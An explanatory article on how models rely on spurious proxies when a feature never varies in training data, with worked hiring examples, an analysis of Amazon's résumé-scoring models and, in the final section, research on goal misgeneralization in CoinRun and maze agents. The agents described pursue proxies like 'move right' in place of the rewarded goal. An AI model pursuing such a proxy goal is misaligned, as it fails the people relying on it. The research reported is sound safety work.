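# When training data lacks variation in a feature: how models come to rely on spurious proxies, with cases from hiring and screening

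## How a feature that never varies drops out of a model

A feature is one recorded property of a case, such as a skill, a word on a résumé or a test score. A machine-learning model estimates how much a feature matters by comparing examples in which it differs. When every example in the training data has the same value for a feature, the model has nothing to compare, so it predicts from whatever else varies with the outcome, which may be something as trivial as a writing habit. Statisticians call this an identification problem. It has become a practical problem in hiring because employers tend to train their models on people who have already passed an earlier filter, and nearly all of those people have whatever the filter required.

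The volume of applications pushes employers towards such models. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) cites one count of more than 250 AI tools for human resources and gives an average of more than 100 candidates per job posting. Some tools score information from résumés against the job description. Others score games, questionnaires or recorded video interviews to give recruiters a shorter list to review closely.

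### Training a screening model

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) points out that people usually say "the algorithm" when they mean two separate programs. The screener takes an applicant's details and returns a prediction. The trainer builds the screener from past cases.

Those past cases look like a spreadsheet with one row per person. One column holds the label, the outcome the model should learn to predict, such as "was hired" or "sold well in the first year". The other columns hold features. People choose the rows, the label and the features, and these choices affect what the model learns. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, if a police force picks arrests as its label, the screener will favour applicants likely to make arrests over those good at building rapport with the community.

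The trainer then sets the weights, which nobody chooses by hand. In the simplest kind of model, the screener multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results, and the trainer looks for the weights that bring those sums as close as possible to the labels. A degree probably gets some weight if graduates did much better than the rest in the past, but handedness gets none if left-handed and right-handed officers did equally well.

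Before training, the firm sets aside part of the spreadsheet, often a fifth of the rows. The last step is to check the screener's predictions on these held-out rows. This check works well for catching a model that has memorised the quirks of its examples.

### One thousand programmers

Suppose a firm has records of 1,000 past applicants for a software job, and all of them can program. Write x = 1 for a person who can program and x = 0 for one who cannot. In these records x is a constant feature, meaning that it has the same value in every training example. A second feature, z, records whether the résumé used assertive verbs. Five hundred applicants used them (z = 1), and recruiters hired 50% of that group. Of the 500 who did not (z = 0), recruiters hired 30%. The firm fits the model

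hired = a + bx + cz

where a is a base score that everyone gets, b is the weight of programming and c is the weight of the verbs.

Because x is always 1, the model predicts a + b for applicants without the verbs and a + b + c for applicants with them. The best fit matches the two observed hiring rates, so a + b = 0.30 and c = 0.20. These are two equations in three unknowns, so b = 0 with a = 0.30, b = 0.25 with a = 0.05, and b = −3 with a = 3.30 all fit equally well. The usual formula for the slope on a single feature (its covariance with the outcome, divided by its variance) also fails, because it gives 0/0 for a constant feature.

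The software still has to return specific values. Many trainers add a penalty on large weights to keep the model from fitting noise, and they usually exempt the base score. A penalty on b alone makes b = 0, because lowering b doesn't worsen the fit as long as a rises to compensate. Penalizing c as well would slightly reduce the 0.20 and leave b at 0. Other firms drop the column before training starts. *sklearn.feature_selection.VarianceThreshold*, a tool in the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, by default removes every feature that has the same value in all samples, without using the outcomes.

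An applicant who cannot program but writes with assertive verbs scores 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, while a programmer who writes plainly scores 0.30. The model's arithmetic is correct, but it is ridiculous to rank the non-programmer higher for a programming job.

The ranking stays the same if we remove the penalty and let the trainer start with all its weights at zero and improve them in small steps, the method called gradient descent. Since x is 1 in every row, each step changes a and b by the same amount, and they end up equal at 0.15 each. In general, gradient descent started from zero picks the solution with the smallest weights overall, a fact that *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) also relies on. The non-programmer with the verbs now scores 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35, which still beats the plain-writing programmer's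 0.30. For any b, the non-programmer scores 0.50 − b, so the order reverses only if b exceeds 0.20, and nothing in the 1,000 rows pushes b above that.

| Weight of programming (b) | Base score (a) | Programmer, verbs | Programmer, no verbs | Non-programmer, verbs | Non-programmer, no verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
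| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The weights on programming and left-handedness are both zero, but for different reasons that can't be read from the weights alone. The police force had both left-handed and right-handed officers, and the trainer found no difference between them. The software firm's applicants did not differ in whether they could program, so its data could not show whether programming mattered.

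The zero weight is an assumption about people the firm has never seen, and a different set of features can lead to a different assumption. A Stanford AI Lab post on work by Fereshte Khani and Percy Liang gives a small example. The outcome depends on three features, each with a true weight of 2, but the single training example varies only in the first. The smallest weights that fit are 2, 0 and 0. If a fourth, irrelevant feature is added that equals the first feature plus twice the second minus twice the third, training can fit the example with smaller weights by putting 1 on the first feature and 1 on the irrelevant one. This is equivalent to weights of 2, 2 and −2 on the original three features. The training example contains no evidence about the second or third feature, so the second weight is right only by luck, and the third is further from its true value than zero would be.

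More flexible models have more of these gaps. If the software firm lets assertive verbs count differently for programmers and non-programmers, by adding a term d that applies only to programmers who use them, the data determine only the sum c + d = 0.20. The value of assertive verbs for a non-programmer, c, is then as unknown as the value of programming.

### What the constant feature does to the proxy

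The weight of the verbs is 0.20 because that is the difference between 50% and 30%. It would still be 0.20 if the programming column were deleted, so programming's lack of weight did not make it large.

Adding the missing non-programmers to the records shows the same thing. Suppose we add 200, 100 with the verbs and 100 without, and that recruiters hired 25 of those with the verbs and 5 of those without. We can now estimate all three numbers: a = 0.05, b = 0.25 for programming and c = 0.20 for the verbs. The verbs count for as much as before, but the plain-writing programmer, at 0.30, now ranks above the non-programmer with the verbs, at 0.25. The verbs alone decided the ranking in the original data because they were the only feature that varied.

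The misreading probably comes from a related problem in which an unrecorded feature does inflate the proxy's weight. Suppose that programming skill varies among the past applicants but nobody recorded it. Recruiters hire 60% of programmers and 10% of non-programmers and ignore the verbs. Programmers make up 80% of the people who use the verbs and 40% of the people who don't. Recruiters therefore hire 50% of the first group (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%) and 30% of the second (0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10%), the same two figures as before. The verbs' entire weight of 0.20 now comes from their correlation with programming, and it would fall to zero if the skill were recorded. A hidden feature can inflate a proxy's weight in this way only if it varies.

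Ignoring a feature does no harm while the feature stays constant. As long as every applicant can program, a model that ignores programming ability correctly treats them all alike in that respect. The harm begins when the feature starts to vary among the applicants the model evaluates, for example because the firm drops the coding test that used to come before the model or advertises the job more widely.

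Epidemiologists met the same difficulty long before anyone automated hiring. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, argued that if everyone in a population is exposed to the agent that causes a disease, the standard ways of comparing sick and healthy people will miss that agent and "will only identify markers of susceptibility". Marmot's 2001 commentary, *Economic and social determinants of disease*, applies this to smoking. If everyone in a population had smoked the same amount, a study within that population would not identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer. Researchers would need a second population that smokes less to see the effect. The markers found in the single-population study may be genuine and explain why one smoker fell ill and another did not, much as the verbs may well explain why recruiters preferred one programmer to another. But it is a mistake to use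 them to judge people from outside the group.

A proxy is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data only because it is correlated with something else. The verbs would be a proxy for gender if men used them more often and recruiters preferred men, but recruiters may simply have liked the verbs. The 1,000 rows are not enough to tell which explanation is correct. Real systems have many possible proxies. Fabris and colleagues mention tone of voice in video interviews, which can stand in for gender, and names and spoken languages on résumés, which can stand in for a migration background.

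A spurious correlation is one that holds in the training data but not among the cases the model will judge. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) restricts the term to changes that occur naturally in passively collected data, so a model's failure on a green stop sign does not count. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) more formally divides the features into a core part and a spurious part. Among cases with a given label, only the core part has the same distribution in training and in use. If résumé coaches teach everyone to use assertive verbs, the verbs become as common among weak applicants as among strong ones, and their correlation with applicant strength turns out to have been spurious. A proxy can also keep predicting for years, as long as it stays correlated with the thing it stands in for.

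An experiment in the Stanford AI Lab post shows how relying on such a feature can lead to errors. A small neural network used photographs of celebrities, plus a column recording whether each person wore earrings, to predict whether they were wearing lipstick. In that collection, people with earrings were almost five times as likely to wear lipstick as not. The network was 82% accurate overall, but only 33% accurate for people who wore earrings and no lipstick. When the experimenters switched the earrings column and left the photographs alone, overall accuracy dropped by about 17%.

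### Why held-out data cannot reveal the gap

The software firm would not notice this in its final test, because the 200 applicants it sets aside from its 1,000 can all program, like the other 800. Each of the three models in the table predicts 0.50 for held-out applicants with the verbs and 0.30 for those without, so all three make the same error on every row and have a mean squared error of about 0.23. A larger test set would not help, because even a million held-out programmers would provide no information about non-programmers.

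The same applies when the firm worries about the proxy itself. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detectors that relied on text length, concludes that the standard split into 80% training data and 20% test data cannot detect such a shortcut, because the shortcut is present to the same degree in both parts. A model that relies on text length therefore scores well on the test data too.

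D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. In their simplest example, as with a + b, the data determine only a combination of two quantities. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, so β = 0.5 with D = 4 fits them as well as β = 0.35 with D = 10, because both give growth of 0.25 a day. Under the standard equations, however, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values and about 36% with the second. In the simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of D at which the fitting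 procedure started.

Epidemiologists get around this by using outside knowledge, such as measurements of how long patients stay infectious. A hiring manager could do the same, since everyone at the firm knows that a programmer has to be able to program. But the trainer works only from the spreadsheet, which doesn't include that knowledge.

### Four conditions that look alike

A constant feature is the extreme case of a wider group of problems. People who write about biased hiring models often treat these problems as the same, but they need different remedies.

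When a feature never varies, the training data contain no information about how much it matters. D'Amour and colleagues call the general condition a lack of positivity, a term from causal statistics that means some combinations of relevant features have no chance of appearing in the data. Adding more rows of the same kind does not supply the missing combinations.

The problem is milder when a feature has a restricted range, meaning that it varies in the training data but less than among the people the model will score. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 applicants can program and ten cannot, with the verbs equally common in both groups. The data now determine b, but imprecisely. One more hire among those ten people would shift it by about 0.10, half the weight of the verbs. Adding more rows of the same kind does help here, but slowly.

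The less a feature varies, the more a standard penalty (one on the squared weights) shrinks its weight. The verbs are split evenly, so their variation is 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 250, while that of programming is only 1,000 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 9.9. A penalty of strength 10 multiplies the weight of the verbs by 250/260 and the weight of programming by 9.9/19.9. If the unpenalised weights were 0.20 for the verbs and 0.25 for programming, the penalised weights are about 0.19 and 0.12. The model again ranks the non-programmer with the verbs above the programmer without them, even though the firm had non-programmers in its data and its trainer did nothing unusual. A restricted range also lowers the correlation between a feature and the outcome. A standard formula can estimate the size of this effect, which matters for the long dispute over test scores in admissions.

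Then there are features that always move together. Imagine that programming and the verbs both vary, half and half, but that every programmer uses the verbs and no one else does. Recruiters hired 50% of the people with both and 30% of the people with neither. The data fix b + c = 0.20 and are silent on how to divide it. Unlike in the case of the constant feature, the proxy may now take credit that belongs to the skill. It could get all of the 0.20 or none of it, and an even-handed penalty would give each feature 0.10. What is missing is independent variation, meaning examples in which one feature changes while the other stays the same. A few programmers who write plainly would start to separate the two. (A constant feature is, strictly speaking, a special case of this, since it moves in step with the base score.)

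Features that nearly always vary together cause a similar problem. Researchers who build models to predict medical traits from DNA have to choose among genetic variants that people nearly always inherit together. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 such models to predict pressure inside the eye, each using different representatives from the same clusters of variants, and trained them on a mostly British population. The models performed about equally well on held-out British data, but their performance varied far more on people the researchers classed as non-British. A model's rank in the British test was only weakly related to its rank in the non-British test (a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order). Choosing representatives by the usual rule worked no better for the non-British group than choosing them at random.

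The last condition is selective labels, where outcomes are known only for the people who were selected. The software firm knows whether it hired each of its 1,000 applicants. If it switches to a more sensible label, such as good performance after a year, it has outcomes only for the 400 it hired. Selective labels often produce a constant feature, because a firm that hires only programmers never finds out how a non-programmer would have done. They can also distort the weight of a feature that varies widely. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires women only if they interviewed worse than average. The data includes many women, but not the ones the manager turned away, and it doesn't record interview performance. Among hires with the same qualifications on paper, the women did worse in the job than the men, so a model trained on this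 data gives a lower score to every woman who applies later. Selecting people on two features at once can also create a correlation between them, which is known as collider bias.

These four conditions all differ from imitation of biased decisions, the usual explanation when a hiring model turns out to discriminate. Suppose the recruiters saw 500 men and 500 women with the same spread of skills and hired 50% of the men and 30% of the women. A model with hiring as its label will estimate that being male raises the probability of being hired by 0.20. The data has no gap here, and the estimate accurately describes what the recruiters did. Kleinberg and colleagues write that bias in past hiring is "baked into the algorithm itself" once a human judgment serves as the label. More rows from the same recruiters would only confirm the estimate, so the firm has to find a better label.

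That suggests we can tell the two apart by adding the kinds of people who are absent from the data, having the same recruiters judge them, and checking whether the ranking changes. The 200 extra applicants changed the ranking of the non-programmer with the assertive verbs, but the women's ranking does not change under this test.

D'Amour and colleagues similarly distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, where the best possible fit to the training data already contains the fault. One example is a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. They expect a structural fault to appear in every model trained in the same way, whereas underspecified models should differ from one training run to the next. Differences between runs are therefore a useful sign of underspecification, but identical results don't rule it out. The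 penalised model in the programmer example sets b to 0 in every run, so a firm that trained it fifty times would get fifty identical rankings and might well conclude that the data determined the ranking.

Both problems can occur in one system. The verbs' 0.20 may only reflect the recruiters' taste, while the absence of non-programmers explains why that taste can count for more than the ability to program. Outsiders seldom see a real system's training data, so they have to argue from partial evidence, as they do about Amazon's résumé-scoring models.

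## Amazon's résumé-scoring models, 2014 to 2017

Most of what the public knows about Amazon's models comes from one Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). Its sources were five people familiar with the project who spoke on condition of anonymity.

In 2014, Amazon set up a team at its Edinburgh engineering hub to write software that would crawl the web to find people worth recruiting. The team grew to about a dozen people. One person familiar with the project said that colleagues wanted an engine that would take 100 résumés and return the top five, whom Amazon would then hire. The software gave candidates one to five stars, like products on Amazon's website. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The training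 data consisted of résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men.

By 2015 Amazon had realised that its scores for applicants to software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. It disbanded the team behind the models by the start of 2017.

Dastin describes what the models favoured and penalised, but does not give the label, the type of model or the weights. Any account of how the models produced their scores is therefore an inference.

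### Little weight on coding skills

According to Dastin, the models gave little weight to skills that were common among IT applicants, such as the ability to write code in various languages. This would be expected if the training data lacked variation in those skills. The word "common" suggests that some applicants did lack them, but a standard regularization penalty also shrinks the weight of a skill that only a few applicants lack.

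Dividing the work among 500 models may have made the problem worse. Programming ability varies widely across all of Amazon's applicants, who include lawyers and warehouse managers, but much less among people who apply for developer jobs in one city. If the team trained each model only on applicants for its own job and location, it discarded most of the variation in programming ability in Amazon's records. But keeping that variation might not have helped much, because the records would mainly show how non-programmers fared when they applied for other jobs.

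The low weight also has explanations that don't involve missing variation. Perhaps successful and unsuccessful applicants listed the same programming languages equally often, in which case these skills did not predict the label and a low weight was correct. The team may also have used software that discounts common words before training starts. One such method, tf-idf, in its classic form multiplies a term's count in a document by the logarithm of the ratio of all documents to those containing the term. If there are 1,000 résumés, the count of a term that appears in all of them is multiplied by log 1, which is zero, while the count of a term that appears in 20 is multiplied by log 50, or about 3.9. With that method, the low weight on common skills would come from the engineers' choice and not from what the models learned.

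### "Executed" and "captured"

One person told Dastin that the models favoured candidates who used verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". As the programmer example showed, a proxy does not gain weight because another feature is constant, so something else must have made these verbs predict the label. Possible causes include a preference for men or for assertive writing, or a link between the verbs and experience that the 50,000 terms measured poorly. Dastin introduces the verbs with the word "instead", which is misleading if it is read to mean that they gained the weight that coding skills lost.

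It is not clear how strongly these verbs indicate gender either. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, trained models to tell men's résumés from women's. They used 348,000 résumés from applicants to eight US IT firms, and paired men and women with similar experience, education and skills. The verbs that most strongly indicated a man in their main model were "married", "tasked" and "inspected", and neither "executed" nor "captured" was in the top 20. Amazon's applicants may have written differently, and a verb can be more common among men without making the top 20, but the claim about Amazon still rests on one person's account.

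### The penalties for "women's" and two colleges

The models also lowered the scores of résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and of graduates of two women's colleges, which Dastin's sources did not name. Dastin says the models were biased because most of the résumés came from men.

If the label is hiring, a male majority among applicants is not enough to produce these penalties. Suppose 800 men and 200 women apply, and recruiters hire a quarter of each group. The records contain 200 hired men and only 50 hired women, but a model that predicts hiring gives gender no weight because the two rates are the same. If recruiters preferred men, the model would reproduce that preference whatever the share of men among the applicants, so missing variation would not be the cause.

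The majority matters more if the models looked for people who resembled Amazon's existing engineers. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, assumes something like this in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*. She writes that software which looks for résumés like those in its training data will almost inevitably reproduce the demographics of the workforce, and that "presumably" few Amazon engineers had attended the two colleges. Such a model could penalise the word "women's" just because it was rare, even if the recruiters had been fair. But unless the software discounted common terms, it should also reward coding skills, since nearly every engineer has them, and Dastin reports that the models gave those skills little weight.

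Other writers describe the label differently. Parasurama and Sedoc write that the model learned from past hiring data that men were more likely to be hired. *The Resume Paradox* (2023) describes a search for applicants who looked like the company's "(largely male) vision of successful employees". Each account implies a different cause for the penalties, and Dastin's article does not show which is right.

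Chance may also have played a part, because each model covered only one job and location. Suppose a model was trained on 2,000 résumés, 20 of which contained "women's", and fair recruiters had hired 10% of all applicants. There is a 12% chance that they hired none of those 20 people, which would make the word look damaging, and a 13% chance that they hired four or more, at least twice the normal rate. Across 500 models, luck would make the word look good about as often as bad. A penalty in most of the models would therefore be strong evidence of a biased label, but a penalty in only a few would be weak evidence. Dastin does not report how many models penalised the word.

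### Unqualified candidates

In addition to gender bias, Dastin's sources reported that the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. The sources blamed problems with the underlying data but did not describe them. A past preference for men does not easily explain these recommendations, since the men Amazon hired were presumably qualified.

Missing variation in the training data could explain why the models recommended unqualified candidates. Most people who apply for a developer job believe they can do it, but a web crawler like the one the team was trying to build also finds people who have never written code. A model that gives coding little weight might rank applicants tolerably well and still put some of these people near the top. However, Dastin does not report whether the unqualified candidates came from the web.

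The sources also said that the results came out "almost at random". The programmer example does not explain this, because its ranking is wrong in the same way every time. A better explanation might be that the models had too many terms for the number of résumés. If a model had 2,000 résumés and 50,000 terms, training would involve 2,000 equations in 50,000 unknowns, and infinitely many sets of weights would usually reproduce every past outcome exactly. Those sets can give very different scores to the next candidate. The data would then lack independent variation among the terms, even if each term varied on its own. Nobody outside Amazon knows how many résumés each model had, or what the team did to limit the problem.

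### Why editing particular words was not enough

Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to "women's" and the names of the colleges. Dastin's sources said the models might still find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates.

They were right, whichever way the engineers made the change. If the engineers only set the weights of those terms to zero, "executed" and "captured" still raised a résumé's score. If they deleted the terms and retrained the models, other words that women use more often could take on some of the deleted terms' weight. As long as the label favoured men, any word that helped tell men from women also helped predict the label.

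Parasurama and Sedoc's experiment gives an idea of how many such words there are. They scored each model's ability to detect gender by the chance that it would rate a random woman's résumé as more likely to be a woman's than a random man's. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. On the paired résumés, a simple model based on word counts scored 0.85. Removing names, contact details, hobbies and words such as "waitress" reduced this to 0.75, but BigBird, a more capable language model, still scored 0.82 on the same stripped text. One of its strongest signs of a woman was "wellesley", a women's college.

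Parasurama and Sedoc then removed the features that BigBird relied on most. Removing 1,000 lowered its score only to 0.78, and it took removing 40,000 to lower it to 0.54. These figures may still overstate how well removing features works, because they removed the features from the test résumés without retraining BigBird, and a retrained model might have learned to use other features.

Removing words does help, however. Parasurama and Sedoc could lower the score to about 0.70 before a separate screening model got worse at predicting which applicants would receive a callback. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) also found that a scoring tool held less information about gender after its developers repeatedly removed gendered words and retrained it. Both efforts went much further than the edits Dastin describes, and neither eliminated gender information without worsening the screening or deleting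 a large amount of text.

### Amazon's response

Amazon declined to comment on the recruiting engine but said it was committed to workplace diversity and equality, according to an early version of Dastin's article that Arab News published as *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). In a later version, Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates" but gave no further details.

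Dastin's sources said that Amazon's recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied on them alone. Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at them. Amazon's account and theirs could both be true if the company does not count searching for people to approach as evaluating candidates. Dastin identifies nobody who missed out on a job because of the tool.

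The outline of the story is credible because it comes from five insiders and Amazon did not publicly deny that the scores were biased. The evidence about the cause is much weaker, since Amazon has published neither the models nor their training data. At the time of the article, it also did not disclose the share of women in its technical workforce. Newspapers around the world repeated the story, but those that relied on Reuters add no independent confirmation.

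Some retellings also go further than Dastin's original report. In *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System*, Meyer (2018) writes in Fortune that the team decided it was impossible to stop the system from finding new ways to discriminate, but Dastin's sources said only that there was no guarantee it wouldn't. They said the project ended because executives had lost hope in it and the results were close to random. Amazon might well have abandoned the tool even without gender bias, since an employer has no use for one that recommends unqualified people.

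Amazon kept what one source called a "much-watered down version" for chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles. Another source said a new team in Edinburgh would try again, this time with a focus on diversity. ERE's *Why Is Amazon Encouraging Recruiters to Resign* (2022) describes a leaked memo about a later Amazon project, Automated Applicant Evaluation, which had begun years earlier.

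### Jared and high-school lacrosse

Another popular story about hiring software is even less well documented. It appears to come from an October 2018 Quartz article by Dave Gershgorn, *Companies are on the hook if their hiring algorithms are biased*. Mark Girouard, an employment lawyer, told Gershgorn about a client who was considering a résumé-screening tool and wanted to know what it prioritised. An audit found that the two factors most indicative of job performance were being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school. The client decided not to use the tool. The article doesn't name the client or the vendor, or give any data from the audit.

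Two later accounts add explanations, though neither cites any data from the tool. Hannah Hilligoss, a Harvard law student, concludes on the blog OnLabor that the algorithm was selecting affluent white men because the pool of past employees was skewed. Tilleke & Gibbins' *The Dangers of Employee Recruitment on Autopilot* (2023) asserts that many high-performing employees had the name and had played the sport.

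Missing variation is one possible cause. If the vendor trained the tool on current employees, they had all passed the employer's earlier checks, so their qualifications may have varied too little to predict performance. The ranking would then depend on names and hobbies, but this would not explain why employees named Jared did better than their colleagues.

Coincidence could explain the link between the name Jared and high performance. Suppose a hypothetical firm has 400 employees, with four people sharing each of 100 first names, and rates a quarter of its staff as top performers. The chance that all four people with a particular name are top performers is about 1 in 256, so there is roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one of the 100 names will look like a perfect predictor. Testing the tool on enough employees outside its training data would expose such a coincidence, because new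 Jareds would do no better than anyone else.

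## A video-game agent trained with the coin always in one place

Nobody outside Amazon can retrain its models on different résumés to find out which explanation of their scores is right. Researchers can run that kind of test in a video game, because they can change how much the training examples vary and keep everything else the same.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to measure how well a program performs on levels it was not trained on. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles to a single coin at the far right. The level ends when the character hits an obstacle, reaches the coin or runs out of time. Software can generate as many levels as the researchers want.

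The agent is the program that controls the character. It learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out actions and training makes the ones that led to a reward more likely. The coin is the only source of reward. But since the coin is always at the right-hand end, an agent that looks for the coin and an agent that just goes right earn the same reward in every level. Because the coin's position is constant, reaching the coin and reaching the end always happen together, and the rewards don't show which of the two mattered.

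### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels of this kind, then tested them with the coin in a random place (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to use them for a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. The term does not imply that the agent wants anything. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires only that the agent's behaviour amounts to doing some other task well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the coin as its example of the problem.

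The training rewards were correct, since the game gave a reward only for getting the coin. The agent's behaviour therefore can't be explained by labels that already favoured one group, which is the main alternative explanation in Amazon's case.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, found that an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.13% of levels with moved coins, while a program that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, so the agent's score is little evidence that it was looking for the coin. A better test compares the same agent with the coin visible and invisible, so that skill at avoiding monsters doesn't affect the result. Shah and colleagues found that their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin. The agents that Langosco and colleagues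 trained missed the coin less often when it was visible than when it was invisible, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents on different mixtures of levels. When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, agents ran past it much less often, and larger shares helped more. Only the placement of the coins differed, so we know, unlike in the Amazon case, that missing variation was a cause of the failure.

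The agents had two parts, one that chose actions and one that predicted how much reward was coming. In another test, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the wall at the end of the level. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The predicted reward peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. The same training had produced two stand-ins for the coin, "further right" and "next to the wall", because the training levels did not separate these two either.

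### Cheese in the corner and a yellow line

The same thing happened in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. If the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. Larger regions helped, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

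Shah and colleagues had more success with a restricted range in CoinRun. They repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to collect coins anywhere. This 20% is how much of the level the coins were spread over, so it isn't comparable with the 2% above, which is the share of levels in which Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place. Shah and colleagues moved the coin a short way in most levels. They placed coins at steps of 10% of the level's length, which leaves three possible positions in that strip, two of them short of the end.

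A second maze experiment tested whether the agent followed colour or shape. The target in training was always a yellow diagonal line, but the test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach it).

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) give a more mundane explanation for such agents' apparent preference for colour over shape. They first noticed that the software shrinks each image before passing it to the agent, which made lines disappear about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. So they drew clearer objects, simplified the maze and trained over 1,000 agents. Most of the first 100 still chose the yellow gem over a red line, but when the line was green, many chose the line while others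 still chose the gem. These agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels.

The likely reason is that the agent receives images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent that happened to detect the yellow line through the green channel would also respond to a green line. This explanation is only partial, because in a version with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. Even so, the 89% figure is poor evidence of a general preference for colour.

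### How much variation is enough

Langosco and colleagues did not try any shares between zero and 2%. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested such shares in three simpler mazes in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly at the right one. In the first maze, the cheese is usually in a corner, and distinguishing levels put it elsewhere. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and distinguishing levels separate the two. In the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests, and only chests earn a reward. Most levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it makes sense to pick up every key. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wastes time.

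The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed mixture, failed in the corner and key mazes until the share reached about 10%. It succeeded in the dish maze from about 1%, so the 2% from CoinRun is not a general threshold.

Rare levels have little effect because they contribute little to the average reward. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 in any level, and 1% of levels are distinguishing. An agent that always heads for the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may well stop with the agent still heading for the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that fully pursues the wrong goal can count as good enough whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than training's margin of error. Longer training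 shrinks this margin slowly. In the dish maze, ordinary training gradually overcame the problem at a share of 0.1% after more than 200 million steps, while at lower shares even 1.5 billion steps were too few.

One remedy, minimax-regret training, changes which levels the agent practises on, and it doesn't require anyone to know in advance what the wrong goal is. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. For a mouse that always runs to the corner, regret is zero when the cheese is there and usually high when it is not. The training aims to make the agent's highest regret on any level as small as possible. In practice, a second program estimates the agent's regret on a sample of levels, stores the levels where it is highest and has the agent practise on those. A more advanced version also makes altered copies of the stored levels.

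Searching for levels with low reward would not work as well as searching for levels with high regret. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in the corner maze, the program usually filled about 80% of its store with mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. An agent learns nothing from these mazes, and their regret is zero because no agent could do better.

In the corner maze, every version of regret-based training succeeded when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed 10%. The best version was robust in all three mazes at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. But it relied on calculating the best possible reward exactly, which is feasible in a small maze but rarely elsewhere. The practical substitute is the highest reward the agent has obtained in that level. With this estimate, the version that copies levels did worse than ordinary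 training in the key maze, probably because the agent rarely got a high reward there and the program therefore underestimated the best possible reward. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) also finds current estimates too poor to identify the hardest levels, and proposes a better one.

Regret-based training also needs levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. When the training levels included none, it succeeded only if the program could create some, for example by moving the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ideal minimax-regret training prevents goal misgeneralization, but the proof covers only levels that the trainer can produce and assumes that the rewards in those levels are correct.

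### Why the easier feature tends to win

Looking for the coin and moving right worked equally well in the original training levels, so the levels alone don't explain why the agents learned to move right. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a proxy often uses simpler features or gives more frequent signs of progress. An agent can move further right at almost every step, but it reaches the coin only once.

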